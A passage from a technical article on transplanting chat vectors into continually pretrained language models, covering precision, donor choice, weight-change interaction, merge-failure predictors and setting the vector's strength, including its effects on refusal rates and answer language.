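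The code above converts each number to float32, a four-byte format with much finer steps, before it subtracts and adds. Bfloat16 can't record a change of less than half a step. If a program adds 0.0004 to 0.17969 in bfloat16, the sum rounds back to 0.17969, and adding another 0.0004 has no effect either. In float32 the two additions accumulate to 0.0008, and the final rounding moves the weight up by one step. Changes can be lost this way whenever the calculation has several stages, such as scaling the vector or adding two vectors. A plain transplant at full strength loses little in bfloat16, because the difference between two nearby bfloat16 numbers is usually exact, but float32 adds almost no overhead and covers every case.

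Saving the merged model in bfloat16 can erase small weight changes, even if the arithmetic was done at higher precision. A bfloat16 step is between 0.4% and 0.8% of the weight it applies to. Wang's figure for the relative size of the whole Mistral 7B v0.3 chat vector was 0.6%, so a typical entry is only about one step. Multiplying a one-step change by 0.4 leaves less than half a step, which is rounded away when the model is saved. A developer who uses such a donor at low strength should also save a float32 copy and check whether the two behave alike.

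### The same model by another route

Since the adapted base is $\theta_{\text{base}} + \delta$ and the chat model is $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau$,

$$\theta_{\text{adapted}} + \tau = \theta_{\text{base}} + \delta + \tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \delta.$$

In the example, the pretraining shift is 0.060, and adding it to the chat model's 0.135 again gives 0.195. If the two routes give different test scores, the difference comes from rounding or from the test. The routes no longer give the same weight when only one change is scaled. Adding half the chat vector to the adapted base gives 0.1875, and adding half the pretraining shift to the chat model gives 0.165.

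Averaging the adapted base and the chat model is a different operation, although some merging tools offer the two side by side:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_{\text{adapted}} + \theta_{\text{chat}}) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau.$$

This halves the changes from both continual pretraining and post-training, so the example weight becomes 0.1575. Averaging more models shrinks each change further. Song and Utiyama merged two or three adapted versions of Gemma with the instruction-tuned model, giving every model equal weight. Over nine tests, the plain equal-weight merges averaged between 58.3 and 65.3 points, depending on the combination, compared with 69.7 to 70.4 when they searched for the best weights. Much of the gap came from one coding test, on which two of the three equal-weight merges scored below 2%.

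### Choosing the chat model

The chat model that supplies the vector doesn't have to come from the company that made the base model. Huang and colleagues added vectors from three chat models built on Llama 2 13B, one at a time, to their Traditional Chinese model. GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 translated questions on a 10-point scale. The Chinese model scored 7.03 with the vector from Meta's own chat model, 6.85 with Tulu 2's and 7.28 with Xwin's. The gaps are too small to rank the chat models on so few questions, but all three vectors produced a working assistant.

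Developers have some choice over which stages of chat training they transplant. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took vectors from successive stages of Tülu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and added them to the Llama 3 8B base. With the vector from training on example answers alone, the model scored 69.1 on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions. With the vector that also included preference training, it scored 82.9. Adding the final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, left IFEval about the same at 82.4 but raised the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 81.1 to 85.1. The last stage is therefore not always worth including, and developers can test each stage if the donor model's intermediate checkpoints are published.

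Specialised donor models also work. Cao and colleagues took the vector of a medical model built on Llama 3 8B and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B base. The result scored 89.4 on clinical knowledge, compared with 94.3 for the medical model and 75.1 for Meta's general Llama 3 chat model. When they instead added half of this vector and half of Llama 3.1's own chat vector to the same base, clinical knowledge fell to 85.7, but the IFEval score rose from 75.4 to 82.3.

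A chat model's name can be misleading about which model it was trained from. DeepSeek published two reasoning models with "Distill-Llama" in their names. According to Cao and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter one started from the Llama 3.1 base, but the 70-billion-parameter one started from Llama 3.3 Instruct, which is already a chat model. Subtracting Llama 3.3 Instruct from the larger model gives only the changes DeepSeek made. Capturing all of the larger model's post-training requires subtracting the base model that Llama 3.3 Instruct was trained from.

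None of these scores measures refusal. A chat vector can't add refusals that the donor's post-training never taught, so a developer who wants them should first test the donor's chat model on harmful requests.

### Donors from another version

A team that has adapted an older base model may want the chat behaviour of a newer release, or the reverse. The chat vector then comes from a different base model than the one the team adapted. Jindal and colleagues tested this by exchanging vectors between the original base models of two versions, without doing any continual pretraining themselves.

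Adding the chat vector from Llama 3.1 8B to the Llama 3 8B base model raised its average test score from 51.6 to 64.3, slightly above the 62.9 of Llama 3's own chat model. Adding the vector from Qwen2.5 1.5B to the Qwen 2 1.5B base model raised its average only from 48.1 to 48.5.

This is partly because there was little to gain on these tests, since Qwen 2's own chat model averaged only 49.7. But the IFEval results show that this isn't the whole explanation. The table compares how much each vector added to the most lenient IFEval score when applied to its own base model and to the other version.

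| Chat vector | Gain on its own base | Gain on the other version's base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +39.2 | +38.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | +34.3 | +32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +10.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | +3.2 | −1.7 |

The Llama vectors kept at least 95% of their effect when transferred. The Qwen2.5 vector lost most of its effect, adding almost 11 points on its own base but little more than one on the older base.

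Lin and colleagues confirmed the Llama result with a different test set-up and found a limit to it. With Llama 3's vector added, the Llama 3.1 base scored 83.3 on IFEval, above the official Llama 3.1 chat model's 80.5. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored only 29.9, close to the 28.8 of Llama 3's chat model and far below the official Llama 3.1 chat model's 50.3. Adding Llama 3.1's vector to the Llama 3 base raised its MATH score from 17.3 to 44.7.

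Cao and colleagues made the same transfer from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with the 70-billion-parameter models and report that the resulting model reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 chat model's performance, with an average score of 75.9 compared with 80.1. The old Llama 3 chat model averages 76.2 on the same tests, so the transfer preserved its abilities on a new base without improving them overall. At 8 billion parameters, the resulting model averaged 59.9, one point above the old chat model and about six below the official one. Transferring between versions is therefore worthwhile mainly when the new base has knowledge these tests don't measure, such as knowledge of a language or a body of documents.

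A developer can also transfer language training to a newer chat model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 15,000 example answers in each of three languages and added each resulting weight change to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Scores on a translated knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2 in Turkish and from 27.6 to 32.3 in Malagasy. The Sinhala score fell from 33.0 to 32.3 because the newer model was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned older one.

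Another experiment by Lin and colleagues provides the most useful evidence on the Qwen result. They took five checkpoints from one training run of OLMo 2 7B, three from its long first stage and two from a short second stage on higher-quality text. They fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then exchanged the resulting vectors. All five share the same starting weights, so only the distance between them varies. The table gives GSM8K scores for two of the checkpoints.

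| Source of the vector | Added to the end of stage 1 | Added to the end of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 24.4 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, 300,000 steps | 32.0 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, 600,000 steps | 39.8 | 17.3 |
| Stage 1, end (929,000 steps) | 60.4 (own vector) | 70.3 |
| Stage 2, 6,000 steps | 22.6 | 77.1 |
| Stage 2, end (12,000 steps) | 24.0 | 75.5 (own vector) |

A vector can transfer poorly even between models with a common ancestor. For the model at the end of stage 2, the vector from the nearest checkpoint did slightly better than the model's own, but the two from early in stage 1 removed most of the model's ability at mathematics. For the model at the end of stage 1, the best transferred vector scored only 39.8, compared with 60.4 for the model's own.

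Instruction following seems to transfer better than mathematics to a checkpoint from earlier in training. When Lin and colleagues added the vector of the finished OLMo 2 chat model to the checkpoint from the end of stage 1, the IFEval score rose from 15.7 to 68.3, not far below the finished model's 75.6. The GSM8K score rose only from 24.4 to 40.2, while the finished model scored 85.3.

Jindal and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the Qwen result, so the explanation here is inference. The two Qwen base models may have started from different random weights, or the newer one may have moved too far from the older. Either would explain why the scores stayed so close to the base model's. Wang's ratios for Qwen2.5 were only 1.1% at 3 billion parameters and 1.5% at 7 billion, and a vector that small would act like faint noise if its entries didn't correspond to the receiving model's weights.

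Model size is the other possible cause. Jindal and colleagues found that results varied noticeably in models of around 1.5 billion parameters and are unsure whether the method works in smaller ones. But they compared a large Llama with a small Qwen, so the models differed in both family and size. Lin and colleagues found that weaker OLMo checkpoints made poorer use of transferred vectors. This gives little support to size here, because the Qwen 2 base was not weak in that sense. It scored 54.5 on GSM8K, above the Llama 3 8B base at 49.6. Ancestry or distance seems more likely to be the cause. Running Zhu and colleagues' test on the two Qwen base models would show whether they are related, and repeating the exchange at 7 billion parameters would show how much size matters.

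The safest chat model to use is the one trained from the same base version as the adapted model. If only another version has a suitable chat model, the developer should test the two base models for common ancestry and then try the vector on the unadapted base, where a failure is easy to see. If the versions turn out not to correspond, *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes re-basin, which reorders one model's units to line up with the other's before the vector is moved.

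## Why adding two weight changes can work

A chat vector comes from post-training the original base model, yet adding it to a continually pretrained version of that model often works. The usual explanation is that the two weight changes, $\delta$ from continual pretraining and $\tau$ from post-training, hardly interact. Calculus makes this precise and shows what evidence would support it.

### The cross term

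Take a single number that the model computes for a single prompt, such as the score of one possible next token before the model turns its scores into probabilities, and call it $f(\theta)$. When the changes to the weights are small, a second-order expansion around the base weights gives

$$f(\theta_{\text{base}}+\delta+\tau) \approx f(\theta_{\text{base}}) + g^\top\delta + g^\top\tau + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \tfrac12\,\tau^\top H\tau + \delta^\top H\tau.$$

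The gradient $g$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The matrix $H$ of second derivatives records, for every pair of weights, how much changing one alters the effect of changing the other. Only the last term, the cross term, contains both $\delta$ and $\tau$. Expanding the adapted base and the chat model in the same way and subtracting isolates it:

$$f(\theta_{\text{base}}+\delta+\tau) - \bigl[f(\theta_{\text{base}}+\delta) + f(\theta_{\text{base}}+\tau) - f(\theta_{\text{base}})\bigr] \approx \delta^\top H\tau.$$

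The expression in square brackets is the additive prediction, which is the base model's output plus the effects of continual pretraining and post-training, each measured separately. If the cross term is close to zero, the chat vector changes the adapted base's output by nearly the same amount as it changed the original base's.

Each combination of prompt and possible next token has its own $f$, and therefore its own $H$. The cross term could be tiny for a request to summarize an article and large for a request for help building a weapon. A transplant preserves the effects of both changes only on inputs where the cross term is small.

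As a simple example, let $f(a,b) = ab$, which is the output of a two-layer network with one weight per layer when its input is 1. The base weights are $(1,1)$, so the base output is 1. Suppose continual pretraining changes only $a$ and post-training changes only $b$.

| Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ | Additive prediction | Actual output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.05 × 1.1 = 1.155 | 0.005 |
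| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 |

The gap equals the product of the two changes. It makes up about 3% of the total change in output in the first row and a third of it in the second. The two changes have a cosine similarity of zero in both rows because they affect different weights, so a cosine of zero doesn't show that two changes don't interact. Changes with a cosine of 1 don't necessarily interact, either. If both changes were to $a$, they would point in the same direction, and the additive prediction would be perfect.

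Most of the chat vectors that Wang measured are small relative to the base weights, and the example suggests that transplants work mainly for this reason. But a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the output, as when a change of 0.6% turned Mistral's base model into an assistant.

A shared starting point also helps. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, give a standard bound for the average of two models:

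$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2)\bigr) - \tfrac12\bigl(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\bigr) \le \tfrac{M}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $M$ is an upper bound on its curvature. Models trained from the same checkpoint usually stay close together, which keeps the right-hand side small. But the bound doesn't cover a transplant, because it assumes that both models are at minima of the same loss, and the chat model and the adapted base were trained on different losses. The bound also applies only to the midpoint between the two models, $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tfrac12(\delta+\tau)$, and a full-strength transplant is twice as far from the base.

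### Near-zero cosines

Several researchers cite the angle between weight changes as evidence that the changes can be added safely. Song and Utiyama trained Gemma 3 27B on a billion tokens from each of several datasets and compared the resulting pretraining shifts with Google's chat vector. The cosines between the shifts and the chat vector were about 0.03, while those between pairs of shifts were 0.29 to 0.31. They conclude that each dataset modifies an independent subspace of the weights and that the vectors combine with minimal interference (unwanted interaction between added weight changes). The two-weight example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the angle.

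Small cosines are also expected, because two random directions in a space of 27 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.000006. A cosine of 0.03 is large by that standard, but it still shows that the pretraining shift is not mostly the chat vector in reverse, which would make the two cancel weight by weight.

The angle between weight changes reveals little about how well a merged model will work. Two of Song and Utiyama's equal-weight merges scored below 2% on a test of short programming problems, while merges of the same vectors with weights chosen by an automatic search scored about 70%. The angles were identical in both cases, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its cosine with another vector. The models merged with equal weights wrote malformed code, for example with missing indentation. Equal weighting also cuts the chat vector to a third or a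 quarter of its strength, so the cause may have been too little chat behaviour rather than interaction between the vectors, but the cosines didn't indicate either problem.

Their observations about training length fit the expansion better. Performance peaked early in continual pretraining, while the shift was still small, and then gradually fell. They warn that developers who train on much more than a billion tokens may need to actively keep the adapted model from drifting too far from its base.

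Cao and colleagues, who introduced ParamΔ, compared the weight differences between chat models and their bases. The difference for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model had a near-zero cosine with both Meta's Llama 3.1 chat vector and the difference for a medical model. Meta's chat vectors for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were clearly similar, which the group attributes to shared training data. These cosines compare one kind of post-training with another, so they are relevant to a developer who wants to add two chat vectors to the same base, but they don't measure how a chat vector relates to a pretraining shift.

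### Predicted and actual benchmark scores

Cao and colleagues also tested additivity with benchmark scores. When they added the Llama 3 chat vector to the Llama 3.1 base, for example, they predicted each score as

$$\text{new base} + \text{old chat model} - \text{old base}.$$

Cao and colleagues then plotted actual scores against predicted ones, with more than 500 points for each model size. The predictions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the actual scores, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.98. They interpret this slope as the efficiency of the transfer, with only 2% lost.

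The fit looks less impressive given how much scores differ between benchmarks. A chat model of this kind scores above 90 on easy tests and below 50 on hard ones. Any prediction that reflects which tests are hard will fit the actual scores well, whether or not the two weight changes interact.

A simpler prediction is that the new model will score exactly the same as the old chat model. The group's published results can be compared with this prediction, and the table gives some of the scores for the 70-billion-parameter models.

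| Test | Additive prediction | Old chat model's score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.2 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 38.7 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| API-Bank (use of software tools) | 60.6 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 93.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Average error over 11 tests | 5.8 | 1.2 | |

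The simpler prediction is much more accurate. It also does better for the 8-billion-parameter models, with an average error of 2.0 points compared with 4.0. One reason is that a base model's score often depends on whether it answered in the expected form. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base scored 1.3 on GSM8K and its Llama 3 counterpart scored 4.4, although both can do much of the mathematics once a chat vector is added. Small differences in such scores are therefore a poor guide to what the new base will contribute.

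The regression is still useful evidence that the transfer rarely goes badly wrong, since a collapse on many tests would have produced points far below the line. It can't show that the effects of the weight changes add up on individual prompts, or that 98% of every behaviour survives. A model could lose most of its refusals without moving any of these points, because none of the tests in the published results measures refusal.

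### How the prompt changes the interaction

A more direct test compares the merged model's output with the additive prediction, prompt by prompt. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*. They fine-tuned copies of each model on mathematics, code and safety answers, and in some experiments also on general instructions, mostly using low-rank adapters. Then they added the task vectors in pairs. For each prompt, they predicted the next-token scores by adding the two vectors' separate effects, and measured how far the merged model's probabilities were from the prediction. They divided that distance by how far the merged model had moved from the base model.

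In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the code and safety vectors interacted more than the code and mathematics vectors by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but by only 0.1 on mathematics. All the vectors had been rescaled to the same length, so length doesn't explain this result. Overall cosines and other summaries of the weights didn't predict which new pairs would interact.

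Weight changes that did related things interacted more. On code prompts, the interaction ratio was below 1% for a code vector and a random vector of the same length, 2.5% for code and mathematics, 8.5% for code and safety, and, most surprisingly, 9.3% for two code vectors from separate training runs. A shift learned from news text may be fairly unrelated to a chat vector, which would be encouraging, but Zhu, Li and Cai did not test any pretraining shifts.

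The format of the prompt mattered as much as its subject. On 60 public code prompts, the two pairs differed by 6.9 points without a template, 0.3 points with the instruction template from the fine-tuning data, and 12.5 points with a chat template that the fine-tuning had not used.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, explains that the ratio fell because the familiar template made its denominator, the separate effects of the vectors, about 13 times larger. The interaction itself didn't shrink. The template doesn't always have this effect. With six task vectors instead of two, the ratio in the template rose from 0.003 to 0.82.

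It makes sense to test a repaired model with prompts both inside and outside the donor's template. A chat service normally applies the template to every message, so results inside it matter most. But people who download an open model can send it raw text or use another template, and interference that was hard to see inside the donor's template may then affect the output. It is unknown how strongly this applies to transplants, because both vectors in Zhu, Li and Cai's merges came from training with the template, whereas in a transplant normally only the chat vector does.

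Their main measure also covers only the first token of an answer. When they ran the code that the merged models wrote, the difference between the pairs was 4.1 points on one test and about zero on another, and neither result was clearly different from chance. Interaction in the probabilities doesn't necessarily make the answers worse.

### Forecasts from the receiving model

The expansion suggests a way to forecast a chat vector's effect before adding it, which is to compute how fast the outputs change as the weights start to move along $\tau$. This rate depends on the starting weights.

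In the second row of the two-weight example, continual pretraining has moved the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$. At the original base, raising $b$ by 1 raises the output by 1, so using that rate gives a forecast of $2 + 1 = 3$. At the adapted base, the same increase in $b$ raises the output by 2, which gives the correct value, $2 + 2 = 4$. The second forecast includes the cross term because it uses the rate after $\delta$ has changed it.

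Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tested this mainly on CLIP vision models they had fine-tuned to classify images. They added a fifth of one task vector to a model already trained on another task. The forecast measured at the receiving model had a cosine of 0.949 with the actual change in the outputs, compared with 0.122 for one measured at the original pretrained model. When they added two fifths of the vector, the drop in accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the forecast and only 0.12 with the cosine between the task vectors.

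Their results complicate the argument from size. When they measured at a point equally far from the receiving model but in a random direction, the forecast was almost as good, at 0.945. Moving back along the receiving model's own training direction spoiled it. Most of the change in the response also happened in the first 50 steps of fine-tuning, when the weights had moved only about a fifth of their final distance. If language models behave the same way, a short pretraining shift could alter the effect of a chat vector more than the shift's length suggests.

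Small trials with language models showed a weaker form of the result. For Pythia 1.4B, an open language model, the cosine was 0.97 to 0.98 at the receiving model and 0.53 to 0.54 at the pretrained one. The forecast could rank changes in loss on fixed text, but it couldn't identify which freely generated answers would get worse.

It is also less accurate over longer distances. For complete merges of the vision models, a single measurement gave cosines of 0.67 to 0.79, and the group needed two measurements along the path to reach 0.96 or more. Adding a chat vector at full strength is a similarly long step. Since adding one takes minutes, a developer will usually learn more by building and testing the model.

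### Warning signs in weights and activations

Other researchers have looked for signs that a merge will fail badly. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, use the variance between task vectors. With two models, the variance at each weight is the square of half the difference between their changes. The group averages this over the weights to get $\bar I$ and computes the score

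$$c\,\sqrt{\bar I / K},$$

where $K$ is the number of models and $c$ multiplies their averaged task vector. Unlike a cosine, this score grows with the size of the changes.

The group tested the score on 22 merges of language models, most of which combined specialists in fields such as mathematics, code and medicine. Seven merges performed far worse than the base model. The score exceeded the group's threshold for five of these and for none of the 15 harmless ones. The group also predicted the results of 14 of the merges before evaluating them and was right about 12. Counting how often the vectors pushed a weight in opposite directions tended to predict the opposite of what happened.

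In one experiment, they continually pretrained one copy of Qwen2.5 1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. The score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, and merging the two models after a billion tokens each was harmless. They estimated that the score would cross the threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens at that learning rate. They then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for up to another billion tokens. Both models got better at predicting text in their own fields, but the average accuracy of their merge fell to 35.8, compared with 56.1 for the original base model.

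This is a good reason to save checkpoints during continual pretraining and to be careful with high learning rates, since the weights may stop combining well even as prediction of the new text improves. But the threshold doesn't carry over to transplants, because both models in this experiment had gone through continual pretraining and neither supplied a chat vector. The group also halved the average of the two changes, whereas a transplant adds both in full. By default they merged only the feed-forward weights, and they did not measure safety.

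One of the two failures that the score missed involved Qwen2.5-Coder and its instruction-tuned version, which are nearly the same model, so the variance between them is small. The merge moved the original Qwen2.5 7B base about halfway towards them, and its accuracy fell from 68.1 to 39.3. The two vectors hardly differed, so the damage must have come mostly from the change they shared. Adding half of a large pretraining shift may therefore be riskier than adding all of it, which at least produces a model that works.

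Differences in the models' internal activity may predict the accuracy lost in merging better than differences in their weights do. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of sentence classification, and merged all 28 pairs by five methods. Four measures of conflict between the weights, including the cosine (p-values from 0.26 to 0.64), had no statistically significant correlation with the loss of accuracy. For the distance between the models' last-layer activity on the same inputs, the correlation had p-values of 0.006 or less for four of the five methods.

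With only 28 pairs, a weak relationship between cosine and failure could have been missed. But Cao, Ran and colleagues also used the activity measure to improve a merge. In a group of eight adapters for Mistral 7B, one task lost 70.8% of its score after merging. When they replaced that task's adapter with ones whose activity was closer to the others', the worst loss in the group fell to between 17% and 20%. *PermDoRA* (2026) reports that, in language models, merging methods that accounted for the weights' geometry did not substantially reduce interference between adapters.

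These studies all concern specialists that developers fine-tuned separately, and a transplant needs a different test. The extra training should make an adapted base process Chinese text differently from the original chat model. A large distance between the two models' activity could therefore indicate successful language learning just as easily as a problem, and the experiments with classifiers and adapters offer no threshold for telling which it is.

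### Failures without a cross term

A small cross term doesn't guarantee a good result. Zhu ran the base model, the two fine-tuned models and their merge on the same prompt, calculated the cross term in the merged model's internal activity and subtracted it. In adapter merges that had collapsed, this repaired almost nothing, and the 7-billion-parameter model recovered at most 4% of its lost performance. The model still failed when Zhu removed the cross term at every position in the text, so the adapters' separate effects were enough to cause the collapse.

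A transplant starts from a better position, because the chat model and the adapted base each work alone. The two weight changes can still add up to the wrong answer. In an invented example, a model can open its reply to a harmful request with either a refusal or a compliant answer, and the base model scores the refusal 2 points lower. Post-training raises the refusal's relative score by 5, so the chat model scores it 3 points higher and refuses 95% of the time. Continual pretraining lowers the relative score by 4. With both changes and no cross term, the repaired model scores the refusal 1 point lower and refuses only 27% of the time.

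A developer can tell these two kinds of failure apart because they already have all four models needed for the additive prediction. If the repaired model gives a bad answer and the additive prediction also favours that answer, the chat vector isn't strong enough to outweigh the pretraining shift on that prompt. If the prediction favours the good answer, the interaction between the two weight changes caused the failure. The calculation subtracts nearly equal numbers, so it should run in float32. When Zhu measured how much of the cross term each layer created, 75% to 90% of the result in bfloat16 was rounding error.

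## Setting the strength of the chat vector

If a chat vector is too weak to outweigh the effects of continual pretraining, developers can raise its strength, α. A higher α also strengthens behaviors they may not want, such as answering in English.

### What α trades

As an invented example, suppose an adapted base receives a harmful request in Chinese. One number measures how strongly the model favours refusing over complying, and another measures how strongly it favours Chinese over English. A value of 0 means even odds, and a value of 2 means an 88% chance of the first option. The adapted base starts at −4 for refusing and +6 for Chinese. Adding the full chat vector raises the refusal value by 6 and lowers the Chinese value by 7.

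| α | Refusing | Chance of refusing | Chinese | Chance of answering in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 27% | +2.5 | 92% |
| 0.75 | +0.5 | 62% | +0.75 | 68% |
| 1 | +2 | 88% | −1 | 27% |

No value of α makes this model refuse reliably in Chinese. The developer has to change the adapted base's starting values, for example by training it on some sample answers in Chinese. If that training moves the starting values to −0.5 for refusing and +10 for answering in Chinese, adding half the chat vector brings them to 2.5 and 6.5. The model then refuses 92% of the time and almost always answers in Chinese.

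### Half strength in a Chinese model

Huang and colleagues saw this trade-off with Chinese-LLaMA 13B, a base model that another group had adapted. They added Meta's Llama 2 chat vector at full and half strength to this model and to Chinese-Alpaca 13B, a version already fine-tuned on example answers in Chinese. GPT-4 gave the answers to 80 ordinary questions scores out of 10. GPT-3.5 judged the answers to 1,400 safety prompts, 200 in each of seven categories, and a language detector checked which answers were in Chinese.

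| Model | Score on ordinary questions | Ordinary answers in Chinese (%) | Unsafe answers to insult prompts (%) | Unsafe answers, all categories (%) | Safety answers in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted base, full vector | 7.07 | 65.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 20.9 |
| Adapted base, half vector | 4.61 | 100 | 47.5 | 16.2 | 99.9 |
| Fine-tuned, no vector | 7.58 | 100 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned, full vector | 7.86 | 66.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 48.1 |
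| Fine-tuned, half vector | 7.89 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 100 |

With the chat vector added at full strength, the adapted base model appeared very safe, but it answered nearly four out of five safety prompts in a language other than Chinese, mostly English. Halving the vector fixed the language problem but also removed much of the chat behaviour. The model gave unsafe answers to almost half of the insult prompts, and its score on ordinary questions fell by more than a third.

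Fine-tuning in Chinese and then adding half the chat vector gave the best result. Most of that result came from the fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned model scored 7.58 without any vector. Adding the full vector gave about the same quality as adding half (7.86 versus 7.89 without a system prompt, and 8.09 versus 8.02 with one), so the main benefit of halving it was that the model kept responding in Chinese.

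The full-strength result is hard to interpret because the published figures give language and safety separately. Of the model's 1,400 answers, 10 were unsafe and about 293 were in Chinese. At most 3.4% of the Chinese answers were therefore unsafe, compared with about 16% at half strength. That is encouraging, but the model may have switched to English on the prompts where its Chinese answers would have been least safe.

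A developer should therefore record the language and safety of each answer together, then calculate the unsafe rate among answers in the target language. A single combined score would hide the problem again, because it would favor the half-strength model, which few teams would release. At least 83% of that model's answers were both safe and in Chinese, compared with at most 21% at full strength.

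Safety prompts led to far more English output than ordinary questions did. One plausible reason is that Meta's safety training was largely in English and taught the model stock English refusals.

Halving the vector isn't always necessary. With the full vector, the group's own Traditional Chinese model answered in Chinese for 92.5% of ordinary questions and 62.6% of safety prompts. After fine-tuning, it answered every safety prompt in Chinese with the full vector. A Korean model with the full vector answered all the ordinary questions in Korean. Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral 7B, scored 7.77 with half of Mistral's chat vector, compared with 7.34 for its official chat version. The group left the best way to choose α to later research.

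Models that write out their reasoning before answering need a language check on that reasoning too. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, trained the Qwen3 8B base on 784 million tokens, mostly Cantonese and other text related to Hong Kong, and added the full chat vector. The result scored about 3% higher than Qwen's own chat model on a Hong Kong benchmark. But on a sample problem, it wrote its reasoning in Simplified Chinese, as Qwen's model does, and so used one character for two different Cantonese words. The benchmark is multiple-choice, so it couldn't detect this. A larger model made the same way scored 1.94 points below its donor chat model, and it had trouble ending about 4% of its answers on an English knowledge test.

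### A broad optimum for Llama and a narrow one for Gemma

Cao and colleagues found that the exact strength hardly mattered when they added the Llama 3 chat vector to the Llama 3.1 base at strengths from 0.5 to 1.5, for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. Most of the score curves were nearly flat, with a shallow peak around 1. They take this as a sign that Meta trained its chat models by about the right amount.

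Song and Utiyama found a much sharper peak. They trained Gemma 3 27B on a billion tokens of English, then added Google's chat vector at different strengths, in steps of 0.1. The average below covers nine tests. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests whether the model can complete short Python functions.

| α | Average | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 1.8 |
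| 0.4 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 45.1 |
| 0.6 | 66.4 | 80.8 | 66.5 |
| 0.8 | 61.3 | 80.8 | 28.1 |
| 0.9 | 58.4 | 80.4 | 8.5 |
| 1.0 | 39.2 | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Google's chat model, unmodified | 39.4 | 15.4 | 2.4 |

The paper attributes the decline at high strength to the chat vector diluting what the model learned in continual pretraining. The last row of the table suggests another explanation, because Google's own chat model, which had no continual pretraining to dilute, scored almost the same as the repaired model at full strength. The drop from 80.4 to 14.9 on GSM8K between α = 0.9 and α = 1 also looks more like a change in how the model presents its answers than a sudden loss of arithmetic ability.

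The test format probably penalised chat behaviour. Every question came with one worked example, and the model had to continue in the same form. Song and Utiyama examined some of the failed programs and found that the chat model often repeated the problem description or returned nothing. A repaired model at strength 0.6 wrote correct code but then added formatting marks that stopped the program from running. By contrast, Meta's official Llama 3.1 chat models scored 84.2 and 95.4 on GSM8K in Cao and colleagues' tests, so their set-up clearly suited chat models.

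Evidence from other models supports this explanation. In *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added the chat vectors of 18 open models to their own base models in steps of one eighth, without any continual pretraining, a method they call partial adaptation. On 21 datasets with worked examples in the prompt, every model did best below full strength, often at 0.5 to 0.6. But the rate at which the models' answers to open-ended questions beat GPT-4's was usually highest at or near full strength.

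| Model | Score at full strength | Best score | Best strength | Change in win rate at that strength (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.8 | 71.3 | 0.5 | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

Llama 3.1 therefore also performs best at a strength near 0.6 when the test resembles Song and Utiyama's. The two optimal strengths seem to differ mostly because of the tests, although the merging methods may also contribute. Song and Utiyama used DARE, which randomly drops some of the weight changes and scales up the rest, while Cao and colleagues added the plain vector.

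For larger models, a small reduction in strength may do little harm. Llama 3 70B scored 4.9% higher on the worked-example tests at a strength of 0.625 than at full strength, while its win rate fell by at most 1% in relative terms. A reduced strength could suit a developer who wants the model to extract data from documents as well as hold conversations. But İrsoy and colleagues tested only in English and did not measure safety.

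Cao and colleagues' flat curves come from the Llama 3.1 base, which had not gone through continual pretraining on a new language, so they don't show that an adapted base will tolerate the same range. The sweep also did not go below 0.5. Their separate experiment with continual pretraining used one invented biography and at most about half a million training tokens. Chinese-LLaMA, which was trained on far more new text, lost much of its chat behaviour at 0.5.

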